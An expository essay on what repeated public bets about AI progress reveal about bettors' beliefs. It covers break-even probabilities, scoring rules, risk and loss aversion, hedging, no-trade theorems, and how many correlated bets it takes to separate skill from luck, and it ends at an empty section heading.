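# What repeated small bets on AI show about the beliefs of forecasters and skeptics

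## What the bets are about and how odds become probabilities

People who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes bet on it. They agree on an event and a date, stake between $100 and about $10,000, and publish the terms, usually on a blog or discussion forum. A handful have done so repeatedly. Because losing a bet costs money, readers tend to treat a bet as better evidence of what someone thinks than an opinion in an essay. If two people bet on AI several times, what can an observer conclude about what each of them believes?

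The events vary widely. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can), Barnett and Besiroglu offered in 2022 to bet that AI would reach at most one of seven milestones by 2026. Several of the milestones were scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate in ...*, Grilo (2025) bet that unemployment in the United States would average no more than 8% in 2027. The economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

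Caplan and Grilo each made more than one bet. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports Caplan's second extinction wager, with Greg Colbourn, and *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out terms under which Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if AI has transformed the world economy by the end of 2044. Colbourn also had a €10,000 bet with Grilo on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. It is listed with other public bets on the *Betting* page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Contributors to the page give several reasons for betting in public, none of which is to make money: to signal how strongly one holds a view, to find the point on which a dispute depends, or to challenge a critic who seems insincere.

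In any one bet, the *forecaster* is the side that gives a large or early AI outcome the higher probability, and the *skeptic* is the side that gives it the lower one. These are positions in a bet, so a professional forecaster can hold either. David Manheim, a "superforecaster" (a title the company Good Judgment gives to people with unusually accurate records), took the high-unemployment side against Grilo, for reasons only partly to do with AI. Yudkowsky recalls, in a comment under Caplan's post, that he lost thousands of dollars in 2016 betting that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol, and that the superforecasters had also leaned against AlphaGo. He was therefore a skeptic in 2016 and a forecaster less than a year later.

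### From odds to a break-even probability

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they privately give it. An observer sees only the terms of the bet and has to infer the credence from them.

In an invented example, a skeptic and a forecaster bet on whether a robot will load and empty a household dishwasher in a public trial before the end of 2028. The skeptic pays the forecaster $2,000 if the robot succeeds, and the forecaster pays the skeptic $1,000 if it does not. Each bettor's *stake* is the amount they pay if they lose, and the *odds* are the ratio of the two stakes, here 2:1.

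Converting odds to probabilities requires *expected value*, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. For someone whose credence in rain is x, the bet's expected value is x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0 = £x, so they should pay at most £x for it. If their credence is 0.8, buying the bet at 70p gives an expected profit of 10p, and buying it at 90p gives an expected loss of 10p.

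The same calculation works for the skeptic. Let p be the chance that the robot fails and the skeptic wins. In dollars, the skeptic's expected profit is

p × 1,000 − (1 − p) × 2,000 = 3,000p − 2,000

which is above zero only when p is above 2/3. That figure is the skeptic's *break-even probability*. For the forecaster, let q be the chance that the robot succeeds:

q × 2,000 − (1 − q) × 1,000 = 3,000q − 1,000

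The forecaster profits on average only if q is above 1/3. In general, a side's break-even probability is its stake divided by the sum of its stake and its winnings. Each side's winnings are the other's stake, so the two break-even probabilities add up to 1. Both sides therefore break even at the same probability of success, here 1/3. A bettor should want the forecaster's side if they think success is more likely than that, and the skeptic's side if they think it is less likely.

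The fraction is easy to invert. Grilo's bet with Manheim used these same two sums, and Grilo first published his break-even probability as 1/3, until a reader pointed out that it was 2/3. Readers can also mistake which side the odds favor. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a longer version of their bet, running to 2030, at 3:1 in their own favor. Anyone who accepted would risk three dollars to win one, and needed a credence above 3/4 that at least two of the milestones would arrive to expect a profit. One reader noticed the direction of the odds only after posting a first reply.

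A bet's price separates people who think the event is more likely than the price implies from those who think it is less likely. In a comment on Grilo's post, Thomas Kwa compared two groups' estimates of the probability that global energy use will jump by about a quarter in a single year before 2035. He gave the median AI expert's estimate as 30% and the median superforecaster's as below 1%. Grilo then proposed a bet that priced such a jump at 25%. At that price, the median AI expert would narrowly be a forecaster, and the median superforecaster would be a skeptic by a wide margin.

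A bettor's *edge* is the gap between their chance of winning and the break-even probability. If the skeptic in the dishwasher bet gives the robot a 10% chance, then by that estimate the skeptic has a 90% chance of winning. The break-even probability is about 67%, so the skeptic's edge is about 23 percentage points. Multiplying the edge by the $3,000 in the two stakes together gives an expected profit of $700. If the forecaster's credence is 50%, that side's edge is about 17 points and the expected profit is $500. Both expect to gain because each uses their own credence, but the bet only moves money from one to the other, so at least one of them must be wrong about having an edge.

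An observer who takes the signed bet at face value learns only that the skeptic's credence is below 1/3 and the forecaster's is above it. Their credences could be 32% and 35%, or 1% and 95%.

Repeated bets narrow the estimate of a person's credence if the odds change. Suppose the skeptic goes on to risk $9,000 to win $1,000 on the same event, which puts their credence below 10%. If they also take the forecaster's side when someone else prices the event at 2%, their credence lies between 2% and 10%. Actual series rarely include bets on the same event at different odds. Caplan's bets cover human extinction and economic growth, with deadlines as far apart as 2030 and 2044, so we can infer little about his credence in one event from a bound on his credence in another.

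### Grading the probability as well as the bet

The payment on a fixed-odds bet does not depend on how far a bettor's credence lay beyond the break-even point. If the robot fails, a skeptic who gave it a 10% chance of success and one who gave it 30% would each collect the same $1,000. Telling them apart requires a stated probability and a rule for grading it. The most common rule is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

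If the skeptic says 10%, the forecaster says 50%, and the robot fails, the skeptic scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and the forecaster scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. If the robot succeeds, the skeptic scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the forecaster again scores 0.25. Saying 10% rather than 50% therefore improves a person's score by 0.24 if the robot fails and worsens it by 0.56 if it succeeds. This is itself a bet on failure, with a stake of 0.56 and winnings of 0.24, and its break-even probability is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24), or 70%. Saying 10% is better than saying 50% only if the robot's chance of failing is above 70%.

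A single score still cannot show whether 10% was the right number, since events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Zhao and Ermon (2021) explain in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* that each case yields one outcome, and nobody can infer a probability from one outcome without making assumptions they cannot check. People therefore judge forecasts in groups. A forecaster has good *calibration* if the stated probabilities closely match how often the events happen (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*). For example, out of fifty events given a 10% chance, about five should occur.

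A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to predict individual outcomes. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 on every toss. Someone who could foresee each toss would give heads a probability of either 0% or 100%, be just as well calibrated, and score zero.

### Probability as willingness to bet

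Inferring a person's credence from a bet relies on an idea from the 1920s. Gillies's *The subjective theory* recounts how the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently, and at nearly the same time, developed a theory in which a probability is a particular person's degree of belief. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, though it was published only in 1931, after his death, and de Finetti was in print by 1930. Both measured belief by betting. De Finetti defined your probability for an event as the fraction p at which you would swap a sure sum of p × S for the right to receive S if the event happens. Ramsey thought that belief shows in action and that people are, in a sense, betting all the time, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. If they were right, an observer needs only arithmetic to get a person's probabilities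 from their bets, but this is an assumption about how people behave, and evidence can count against it.

Unlike an ordinary wager, the procedure these theorists had in mind requires a person to name his rate before he knows which side of the bet he will take. In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks a man to name his rate for an event, then chooses the size of the prize and whether he will bet for the event or against it. If he knew he would be betting for it, he would name a low rate to get better terms, and if he knew he would be betting against it, he would name a high one. Because he doesn't know, he does best to name the rate he believes. People who bet on AI know their side from the start and haggle for better odds. When commenters suggested that Manheim should have had better odds from Grilo, Manheim replied that he would of course have been happy to get them.

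A person may also have no single rate they consider fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone's buying and selling prices can differ if their credence is imprecise. Zhao and Ermon describe someone who is sure only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. That person should accept a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails, and should also accept the same bet with heads and tails swapped, because each breaks even at a 40% chance of winning. They can reasonably decline an even-money bet on either side. Refusing a bet at one set of odds therefore need not mean that a person is hiding a firm opinion.

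Ramsey and de Finetti also argued that betting rates should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone would pay $200 for a bet that pays $1,000 if a robot first passes the dishwasher trial in 2027, and $200 for the same bet on 2028, but would sell for $300 a bet that pays $1,000 if the first pass comes in either year. An opponent can buy the two-year bet from them for $300 and sell them the two single-year bets for $400 in total. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the opponent keeps $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. A person is open to one exactly when their rates break the laws of probability. This gives a series of bets one advantage over a single bet, because an observer can check whether bets on related events are consistent with each other.

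The size of the stake was a problem for the theory from the start. Large sums distort the measurement because a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and someone with £500 in savings would be unwise to stake all of it on tomorrow's rain, whatever they believe about the weather. De Finetti proposed keeping the sums small, but Ramsey objected that small sums introduce another distortion, the "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies thinks a stake can usually be small enough not to hurt the bettor but large enough to make them think seriously, at least when the bettor is trying to cooperate. Silas Barta, a commenter on Caplan's post, complained that the stakes in the bet with Yudkowsky were too small to be a costly way to show sincerity, because they were trivial beside the bettors' incomes over the life of the bet.

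## What accepting a bet does and does not show about a belief

An accepted bet sets a minimum on the bettor's credence that they will win, provided they care only about the money, and a refused bet can set a maximum. The dishwasher skeptic, who risks $2,000 to win $1,000, must give the robot at least a 2/3 chance of failing. If the same skeptic declines to risk $3,000 to win $1,000, which would need a 3/4 chance to break even, their credence in failure is between 2/3 and 3/4.

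Published bets seldom come with a list of refused offers, so readers usually see only the agreed odds, which depend on how the two people bargained. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) point out in *Don't Bet on It* that any two people with different probabilities for an event can design a bet that gives each of them a positive expected profit. Any price between their two probabilities works, so they need a way to choose one, and an obvious way is to split the expected profit equally.

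Let S be the skeptic's credence that the robot succeeds, F the forecaster's, and m the probability of success at which both sides break even. For each dollar in the two stakes together, the forecaster expects to gain F − m and the skeptic expects to gain m − S. These are equal when

m = (F + S) / 2

With credences of 10% and 50%, m is 30%. If the stakes add up to $3,000, the skeptic puts in $2,100, the forecaster puts in $900, and each expects to make $600. But credences of 29% and 31% would give the same odds, as would 1% and 59%. Someone who knows that the bettors split the expected profit equally can work out only the sum of their credences from the odds, and would be wrong about both people if they took 30% to be either one's credence.

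Bargaining also gives each side a reason to misstate its credence. If the skeptic claims 20% instead of 10%, the midpoint moves to 35% and the skeptic's expected profit rises from $600 to $750. A probability that someone announces while the odds are still being negotiated is therefore weaker evidence of their belief than one they published earlier for another purpose.

The bracketing method has a different problem when bettors have a range of credences instead of a single one and refuse both sides of a bet at any price inside the range. Zhao and Ermon prove that the full set of bets such a person accepts identifies both ends of the range, so an observer would need to find two thresholds instead of one. Accepting a bet still shows that the whole range lies on the favorable side of the break-even point, but refusing one now shows only that some part of the range lies on the unfavorable side.

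### Side value and hassle

People who bet on AI in public often want something besides the money, such as attention for a cause or a chance to challenge a critic. Let v be the dollar worth of these extras, which is the bet's *side value*, and suppose the bettor gets it whether they win or lose. With stake s, winnings w and chance of winning p, the bet is worth accepting when

p × w − (1 − p) × s + v ≥ 0

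which rearranges to

p ≥ (s − v) / (s + w)

When v is zero, this is the ordinary break-even probability. A positive v lowers the threshold by v divided by the sum of the two stakes, so the same side value changes the threshold more in a smaller bet. If the bet brings hassle instead of publicity, v is negative and the threshold rises. The table gives the chance of winning that a skeptic needs at 2:1 odds.

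| Stake / winnings | No side value | Publicity worth $200 | Hassle costing $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 / $10,000 | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| $2,000 / $1,000 | 66.7% | 60.0% | 68.3% |
| $200 / $100 | 66.7% | 0% | 83.3% |

The main weakness of small stakes is that publicity can cover the whole loss. If publicity is worth $200 to the skeptic, it lowers the bound in the $2,000 bet from 67% to 60%, so accepting that bet is still evidence about the skeptic's beliefs. In the $200 bet, the same publicity covers the entire stake, so the skeptic should accept even if they are certain to lose.

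Many small bets do not necessarily reveal more about a belief than one does. If each new bet brings another $200 of publicity, ten bets of $200 against $100 reveal as little as one. If the publicity comes only once for the whole series, the skeptic risks $2,000 in total for the same $200 of publicity, and must again believe that their average chance of winning is at least 60% for the bets to be worthwhile. So the observer needs to know whether a bettor's tenth bet attracts as much attention as the first.

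Hassle can make a person refuse a bet they expect to win. In a December 2024 post on the economics site Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner explained why he does not bet on his own claims. He dreaded chasing strangers for payment and having trolls taunt him with demands for more bets. He would feel bad if he lost, and also if he won $50 from a friend. Before that year's presidential election, he had published an estimate that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning, while he recalled betting markets at 60% to 65%. At a price of 60%, he could have risked $60 to win $40, with an expected profit of $15 by his own estimate, but he did not think a small win was worth the trouble of opening an account. An observer who saw only the refusal might have concluded that he gave Trump less than a 60% chance.

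In principle, bets of two sizes can separate side value from credence. Suppose the smallest winnings a skeptic would accept are $40 for risking $200 and $640 for risking $2,000. On its own, the first bet suggests a credence of 83% and the second suggests 76%. The larger bet adds $1,800 to the stake and $600 to the winnings while the side value stays the same, so the skeptic must consider risking $1,800 to win $600 exactly fair. That puts their credence at 75% and the side value at $20. Bettors rarely publish the worst terms they would take. But if someone accepts the same odds again at ten times the stake, an observer can at least rule out a small side value as the reason.

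### Risk aversion

Raising the stake makes side value less important, but it makes the bettor's dislike of risk matter more. Economists usually describe this dislike with *expected utility theory*, in which people weigh each outcome by how much they value the wealth it would leave them with, and an extra dollar is worth less to them the more they already have. Losing $2,000 then hurts a bettor more than winning $2,000 helps, so the bettor wants a chance of winning above the break-even probability.

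How far the required chance of winning exceeds the break-even chance depends on the bettor's wealth. Assume that the value a person gets from wealth rises with its logarithm, so an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. A skeptic with $200,000 who risks $2,000 to win $1,000 then needs a 66.8% chance of winning, barely above the break-even 2/3. A skeptic with $10,000 needs 70% for the same bet. If the richer skeptic instead risked $100,000 to win $50,000, they would need 76%, and a refusal would no longer show that they gave themselves less than a 2/3 chance of winning.

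The economist Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) that this explanation of caution works only for large sums. If a person's dislike of risk comes only from the falling value of extra wealth, then even slight caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

Suppose someone always refuses a coin toss that would lose them $10 or win them $11. Then the next $11 they could gain are worth no more to them than the last $10 they own, so each new dollar is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much. If they gain the $11 and still refuse the same toss, each dollar of the following $11 is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as a dollar of the previous $11, and the same holds for every further $11. After 20 of these gains, or $220, a dollar is worth at most 15% of what it was worth at the start, and after $880 it is worth at most 1/2,000. The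 value of each added dollar falls so fast that any amount they could gain is worth less to them than $110 of what they already have. They would therefore refuse a coin toss that could lose them $110 and win them any sum.

Rabin's own bound is a little tighter, at $100. He lists many such pairs in a companion chapter (Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*), and four of them cover the range of sums in public AI bets:

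| Someone who always refuses this coin toss | would also refuse to risk this sum for any prize |
|---|---|
| lose $100 / win $110 | $1,000 |
| lose $1,000 / win $1,050 | $20,000 |
| lose $1,000 / win $1,250 | $6,000 |
| lose $10,000 / win $11,000 | $100,000 |

The result holds even if a person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. For example, someone who turns down a coin toss to lose $100 or win $105 whenever they have less than $350,000 must, at $340,000, also turn down one to lose $4,000 or win $635,670.

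If people followed expected utility theory, anyone with a sensible attitude to large risks would be close to neutral about risking $100 or $1,000, and an observer could interpret their small bets without correcting for risk. Yet many people refuse the coin tosses in the left-hand column. Rabin's preferred explanation is *loss aversion*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people dislike a loss considerably more than they like a gain of the same size. Suppose a lost dollar counts twice as much as a won one. A skeptic at 2:1 odds then needs an 80% chance of winning instead of 67%, and reducing the stake from $2,000 to $200 doesn't remove this distortion.

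Economists have not settled on a replacement for expected utility theory that an observer could use to calculate how large the correction should be. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to more general theories of choice, so abandoning expected utility does not by itself solve the problem.

Loss aversion also affects how people respond to a series of bets. Rabin discusses an example from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused a coin toss that would either lose him $100 or win him $200. A hundred such tosses would have an expected profit of $5,000, with only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. A loss-averse person might refuse each toss offered alone but accept all hundred as a package. Offers to bet on AI tend to arrive one at a time, years apart, so people who judge each offer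 separately may turn down a series they would have accepted whole. A package of AI bets is less safe than one of coin tosses, however, because one surprise about the pace of progress can decide many of the bets together.

Loss aversion and risk aversion both make bettors demand a higher chance of winning. Accepting a bet therefore still shows that a bettor puts their chance of winning at or above the break-even probability, and probably above it, but refusing doesn't reliably show that they put it lower. Positive side value has the opposite effect, so it makes acceptance weaker evidence of what a bettor believes and leaves refusal more informative.

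### Can the size of the stake measure confidence?

The *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, appears to let an observer infer from the size of a stake how far a bettor's credence lies beyond the break-even point. It gives the fraction of their wealth that a person should stake to make that wealth grow as fast as possible over a long run of bets.

Let f be the fraction staked and b the net odds, meaning the winnings per dollar staked. A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + fb, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the growth rate depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers:

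p × log(1 + fb) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is largest when

f = p − (1 − p) / b

For an observer who knows the fraction and wants the credence, the formula turns round:

p = (fb + 1) / (b + 1)

Someone who stakes 1% of their wealth at even odds has f = 0.01 and b = 1, which gives p = 1.01 / 2, or 50.5%. Taken literally, the rule implies that this bettor thinks the question is almost a coin toss.

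That conclusion would usually be wrong, because almost nobody stakes as much as the rule recommends. The dishwasher skeptic, with a 90% credence in failure and b = 0.5, would have to stake 70% of their wealth. If they have $200,000, that is $140,000, and they would need an opponent willing to put up $70,000. A skeptic who stakes $2,000 may be limited by what the forecaster can afford, may distrust their own probability, or may want to be able to pay the mortgage if they lose. The inverted formula still gives a lower bound on the credence of people who are unwilling to bet more than the Kelly amount, but for a stake of 1% of wealth at these odds, the bound is only about a third of a percentage point above break-even. An observer could infer strong confidence from the stake alone only if someone risked a large share of their wealth, and public bets on AI have rarely involved such sums.

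### Bets that work as insurance

The calculations so far treat a dollar as equally valuable whether or not the event happens. That assumption fails for many bets about AI, because the event can change how much the bettor needs money. Take a professional housekeeper who would lose clients if robots could do the dishes. She is offered the forecaster's side of the dishwasher bet, in which she stakes $1,000 to win $2,000 if the robot succeeds. Suppose that, with fewer clients, each dollar would be worth twice as much to her. If her credence in success is q, she should accept when

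q × 2 × 2,000 ≥ (1 − q) × 1,000

That holds whenever q is at least 1/5, although the break-even probability is 1/3. At a credence of 25%, she would expect to lose money on average but would still be right to accept, because the bet insures her income. An observer who assumed she was betting only to profit would put her credence above 1/3.

More generally, if money is worth k times as much when the event happens, the threshold for betting on it is s / (s + kw). When k is below 1, the threshold rises. A forecaster who owns shares in chip companies, for example, might be much richer after an AI boom, so a dollar won then would matter less to them. With k = 1/2, their threshold at the same odds would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Manheim has said that his high-unemployment bet with Grilo is a hedge for him, which suggests that his k is above 1.

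Repeated bets cannot correct this error. Suppose an observer offers the housekeeper bets on the same event at dozens of different odds and finds the point where she switches sides. That point will be 1/3 if her credence is 1/5 and k is 2, but also if her credence is 1/3 and k is 1. Her choices depend on the product of credence and the value of money, so no number of bets on the event can separate the two.

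*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, an analysis by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler first published in 1988 and reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), compares three more elaborate ways of paying experts for their probabilities: lotteries, scoring rules, and notes that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. All three reveal an expert's true credence if each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert. If it isn't, but the expert has no other stake in the event, the lottery method still works, and the other two become accurate as the payments shrink towards zero. If the expert does have another stake in the event, all three can give the wrong answer.

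The same problem limits how much de Finetti's advice to keep the sums small can help. A small bet has little effect on the housekeeper's wealth, but the robot threatens her income, so a dollar is worth more to her if it succeeds, however small the bet. To correct for this, the observer has to find out what she stands to lose, and can't learn that from the terms of the bet.

### What an offer to bet reveals

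An offer to bet can also change the belief it is meant to measure. Ramsey wrote in the 1920s that proposing a bet to someone "may inevitably alter his state of opinion" (quoted in Morris 1997, *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*). Morris also quotes a textbook's example of someone who announces, in a room full of meteorologists, that the chance of rain tomorrow is 95%. If the meteorologists all rushed forward waving money, most people in that position would want to reconsider the 95%.

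The mathematical study of this effect begins with the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann considered two people who start with the same *prior*, the probability each gives an event before seeing any evidence, and then see different evidence. Suppose their revised probabilities are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows both figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two probabilities must then be equal. If one person says 10% and the other says 50%, each should treat the other's figure as a summary of evidence they have not seen, and keep adjusting until the figures match.

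Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the idea from stated opinions to bets and trades, with an example that shows how an attractive bet can fall apart. A forecaster wins $1 from a skeptic if an event happens and pays the skeptic $1 if it does not. The evidence can be in any of five states. Neither person always knows which state is the true one, but both know this table:

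| State | Probability of this state and the event | Probability of this state and no event | The forecaster learns it is | The skeptic learns it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true state is 3. The forecaster knows only that it is 3 or 4, and calculates a 2/3 chance of the event by adding up those two rows. The skeptic knows only that it is 2 or 3, and calculates a 1/3 chance the same way. Each sees a 2/3 chance of winning an even-money bet, so they accept it if neither thinks about the other's reasons.

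Now suppose each of them does think about the other's reasons. In state 5 the forecaster would know that the event has only a 1/5 chance, and would refuse to bet. A skeptic who has learned "4 or 5" can therefore infer that if the forecaster is willing to bet, the state is 4. The event has a 3/4 chance in that state, so the skeptic refuses too. The forecaster, who has learned "3 or 4", can work out that the skeptic would refuse in state 4, so if the skeptic accepts, the state must be 3. The forecaster's chance of winning is then 1/2 rather than 2/3, and a forecaster with even a slight dislike of risk will turn the bet down. The skeptic can reason the same way and reach the same conclusion.

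Under Milgrom and Stokey's general theorem, new private information cannot lead traders to a trade that benefits any of them if it is common knowledge that they all find the trade acceptable. The theorem applies when the traders dislike risk or are indifferent to it, and agree on how to interpret evidence, though they may start with different probabilities for the event itself. They must also have already made every trade that could benefit them all, including any bets that their different starting probabilities justified and any insurance they wanted. Geanakoplos and Sebenius reach a similar conclusion about two people who discuss whether a proposed bet is acceptable. If they share priors and each knows what kind of evidence the other could have, the discussion reveals enough to make the bet unacceptable.

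The theorem does not rule out a first bet between two people who have always disagreed about AI, and Morris calculates how large their disagreement has to be. In his example, each bettor has a prior and then receives a private signal about the event, and each knows the other's prior and how reliable the signals are. They bet only if the forecaster's prior odds on the event are more than four times the skeptic's. Priors of 50% and 25% are odds of 1:1 and 1:3, which differ only threefold, so those two people would not bet with each other at any price.

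Priors of 50% and 10% differ ninefold in odds, so a bet is possible. A forecaster whose own signal is neutral still has a credence of 50%, an apparent edge of 17 points over the dishwasher price of 1/3. But the skeptic accepts only if their signal is not too favorable to the robot. Under Morris's formulas, once the forecaster allows for that, the skeptic's willingness to bet lowers the forecaster's credence to 28%. That is below the price, so the forecaster should refuse. An observer who saw the refusal might suspect that the forecaster's published 50% was a bluff, when the forecaster had in fact learned something from the offer.

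The same effect can make the bracketing method fail. In another of Morris's examples, with only two kinds of signal, a forecaster whose own evidence gives the event a 71% chance will bet on it at a price of 70%, refuse at 60%, and accept again at 50%. The forecaster refuses at 60% because the skeptic will bet at that price only after seeing evidence against the event, and the lower price does not make up for that evidence. An observer who assumed that anyone willing to buy at 70% would also buy at 60% could not explain the refusal.

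People who know these results bet anyway, and the theorems' conditions suggest several explanations. They may accept a bet for publicity or as a hedge, whether or not they have better information. Some also bet to discipline their own thinking. A reader replying to Sumner's Econlib post argued that friends who bet trivial sums have to make vague claims concrete, and often find that they never disagreed.

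Another explanation is that the bettors have different priors, which may come partly from overrating their own reasoning. Cowen and Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, attribute much ordinary disagreement to people's prior belief that they reason better than others. They find this hard to defend, since people criticize the same self-favoring standard in others. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues further that people who agree sufficiently about where their priors came from must have the same priors. If he is right, a skeptic and a forecaster who still disagree after a full discussion must also disagree about where their priors came from.

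A shared prior might not be enough to prevent a bet either. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* challenges the assumptions behind Aumann's theorem. The usual argument for a common prior is that differences in probability should reflect only differences in information. The paper argues that this shows at most that rational people use the same prior, but leaves open whether they know what that prior is. Two people who bet on AI cannot look up each other's priors, and each may attribute the other's estimate to a strange prior when it actually reflects evidence.

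Experimental evidence also suggests that people learn too little from what others do. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave subjects enough information to reach agreement, but the subjects continued to disagree. They used information they received directly but discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, perhaps because they were too skeptical of those people's judgment. A forecaster who behaved like these subjects would revise their credence after reading the results of a failed robot trial, but would hardly revise it after meeting a skeptic who had read those results and wanted to bet $2,000.

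## How many bets it takes to tell skill from luck

Even an observer who knew exactly why two people bet would have to allow for luck in the results. Suppose the dishwasher skeptic bets against a long series of AI milestones, always risking $2,000 to win $1,000, and truly has an 80% chance of winning each time. The expected profit is $400 a bet, but each bet either wins $1,000 or loses $2,000. The *standard deviation* of the results, which measures how far they typically fall from the average, is $1,200.

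If the bets are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others, then n bets have an expected profit of $400 × n and a standard deviation of $1,200 × √n. Profit therefore grows faster than luck. A common rule of thumb is to take a result seriously once it is two standard deviations from zero, and the skeptic's expected profit gets there when

400n = 2 × 1,200√n

which gives n = 36. For any bettor with a chance p of winning, the same calculation comes to

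n = 4p(1 − p) / edge²

so halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of bets. At the skeptic's odds, the number depends heavily on how good the skeptic really is:

| True chance of winning | Edge (percentage points) | Expected profit per bet | Independent bets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | $100 | 756 |
| 75% | 8.3 | $250 | 108 |
| 80% | 13.3 | $400 | 36 |
| 90% | 23.3 | $700 | about 7 |

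Ten bets would be a long record for someone who bets on AI in public. The skeptic must win at least seven of them to come out ahead. A skeptic with an 80% chance of winning each bet still has a 12% chance of losing money over the ten. A skeptic with no edge, who wins two bets in three on average, has a 56% chance of making money. If an observer starts out thinking these two cases equally likely, learning that the skeptic made money over ten bets should raise the probability of skill only from 50% to 61%.

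Knowing the exact score doesn't help much more. Each win multiplies the odds that the skeptic is skilled by 1.2 (80% divided by 66.7%), and each loss multiplies them by 0.6. Eight wins and two losses, the most likely result for the skilled skeptic, also leave the observer 61% confident that the skeptic is skilled. Even after 36 bets, a typical record of 29 wins and 7 losses raises that confidence only to 85%, and a skeptic with no edge would do at least that well 5% of the time.

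How the observer heard of this skeptic also matters. Among twenty people with no edge who each make ten such bets, about two should win nine or more. If people share only those two records, they are much weaker evidence of skill than the same results from someone the observer had picked in advance.

### Bets that win or lose together

All of these figures assume that the bets are independent, but bets on AI probably are not. Most of them depend on the same rate of progress, which depends on things like computing power and investment. A single new model can also pass several benchmarks at once.

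Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent bets and 1 for bets that always win or lose together. If every pair of bets has the same correlation, n bets carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 36 bets are worth 36 / 11.5, or about 3. The first ten are already worth 2.7, so the next 26 add less than half a bet. However many bets the skeptic makes, the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3.

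Suppose AI progress over the next few years has a 3/4 chance of being slow and a 1/4 chance of being fast, and the skeptic has a 93% chance of winning each bet if it is slow and a 41% chance if it is fast. Their overall chance of winning a bet is still 80%, and the correlation between bets is about 0.3. Over 36 bets, they should finish about $28,000 ahead if progress is slow and about $28,000 behind if it is fast. Their chance of losing money is therefore about 25%, compared with 2% if the bets were independent. The observer learns whether progress was slow or fast, but that single outcome can't show whether the skeptic was right to give slow progress a 3/4 chance.

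*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can reward overconfidence. In 2023, a forecaster who thought the 2024 presidential election was a coin toss might have had to predict many events in American politics in 2025. They could have assumed one winner and made every forecast fit, which would have produced an excellent record half the time. If many people or models do this with different assumptions, whoever ranks first probably looks better than they are. Someone betting on AI could do the same by treating one view of progress as certain and betting on everything that follows from it.

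The value of ρ for actual AI bets is unknown, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Some indirect evidence suggests that ρ is not small. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how AI models rank on different benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. That figure would be the wrong value for ρ in the formula, because it describes models, many of them released years apart, and not the outcomes of bets. But it does suggest that a skeptic who has bet against five benchmarks has not made five separate judgments.

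Charles Dillon examined 41 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether some AI development would happen by a given date (*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*). The site's users expected about 17 of the developments to happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the users' probabilities were right, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of a total that low. But Dillon treated the result as weak evidence that users expected too much, because he thought progress on the questions was correlated, so one slow period could have held back many of the developments.

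A bettor can make their record more informative by taking the forecaster's side of some bets and the skeptic's side of others, according to the price. Their results then depend less on the overall pace of progress, since a surprise that loses one bet may win another. Spreading the bets over several periods also helps, provided the bettor makes each new set of bets after the previous period has ended. Paleka and colleagues recommend the same for tests of AI models, so that one election or pandemic doesn't affect every period.

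### Records that are still open

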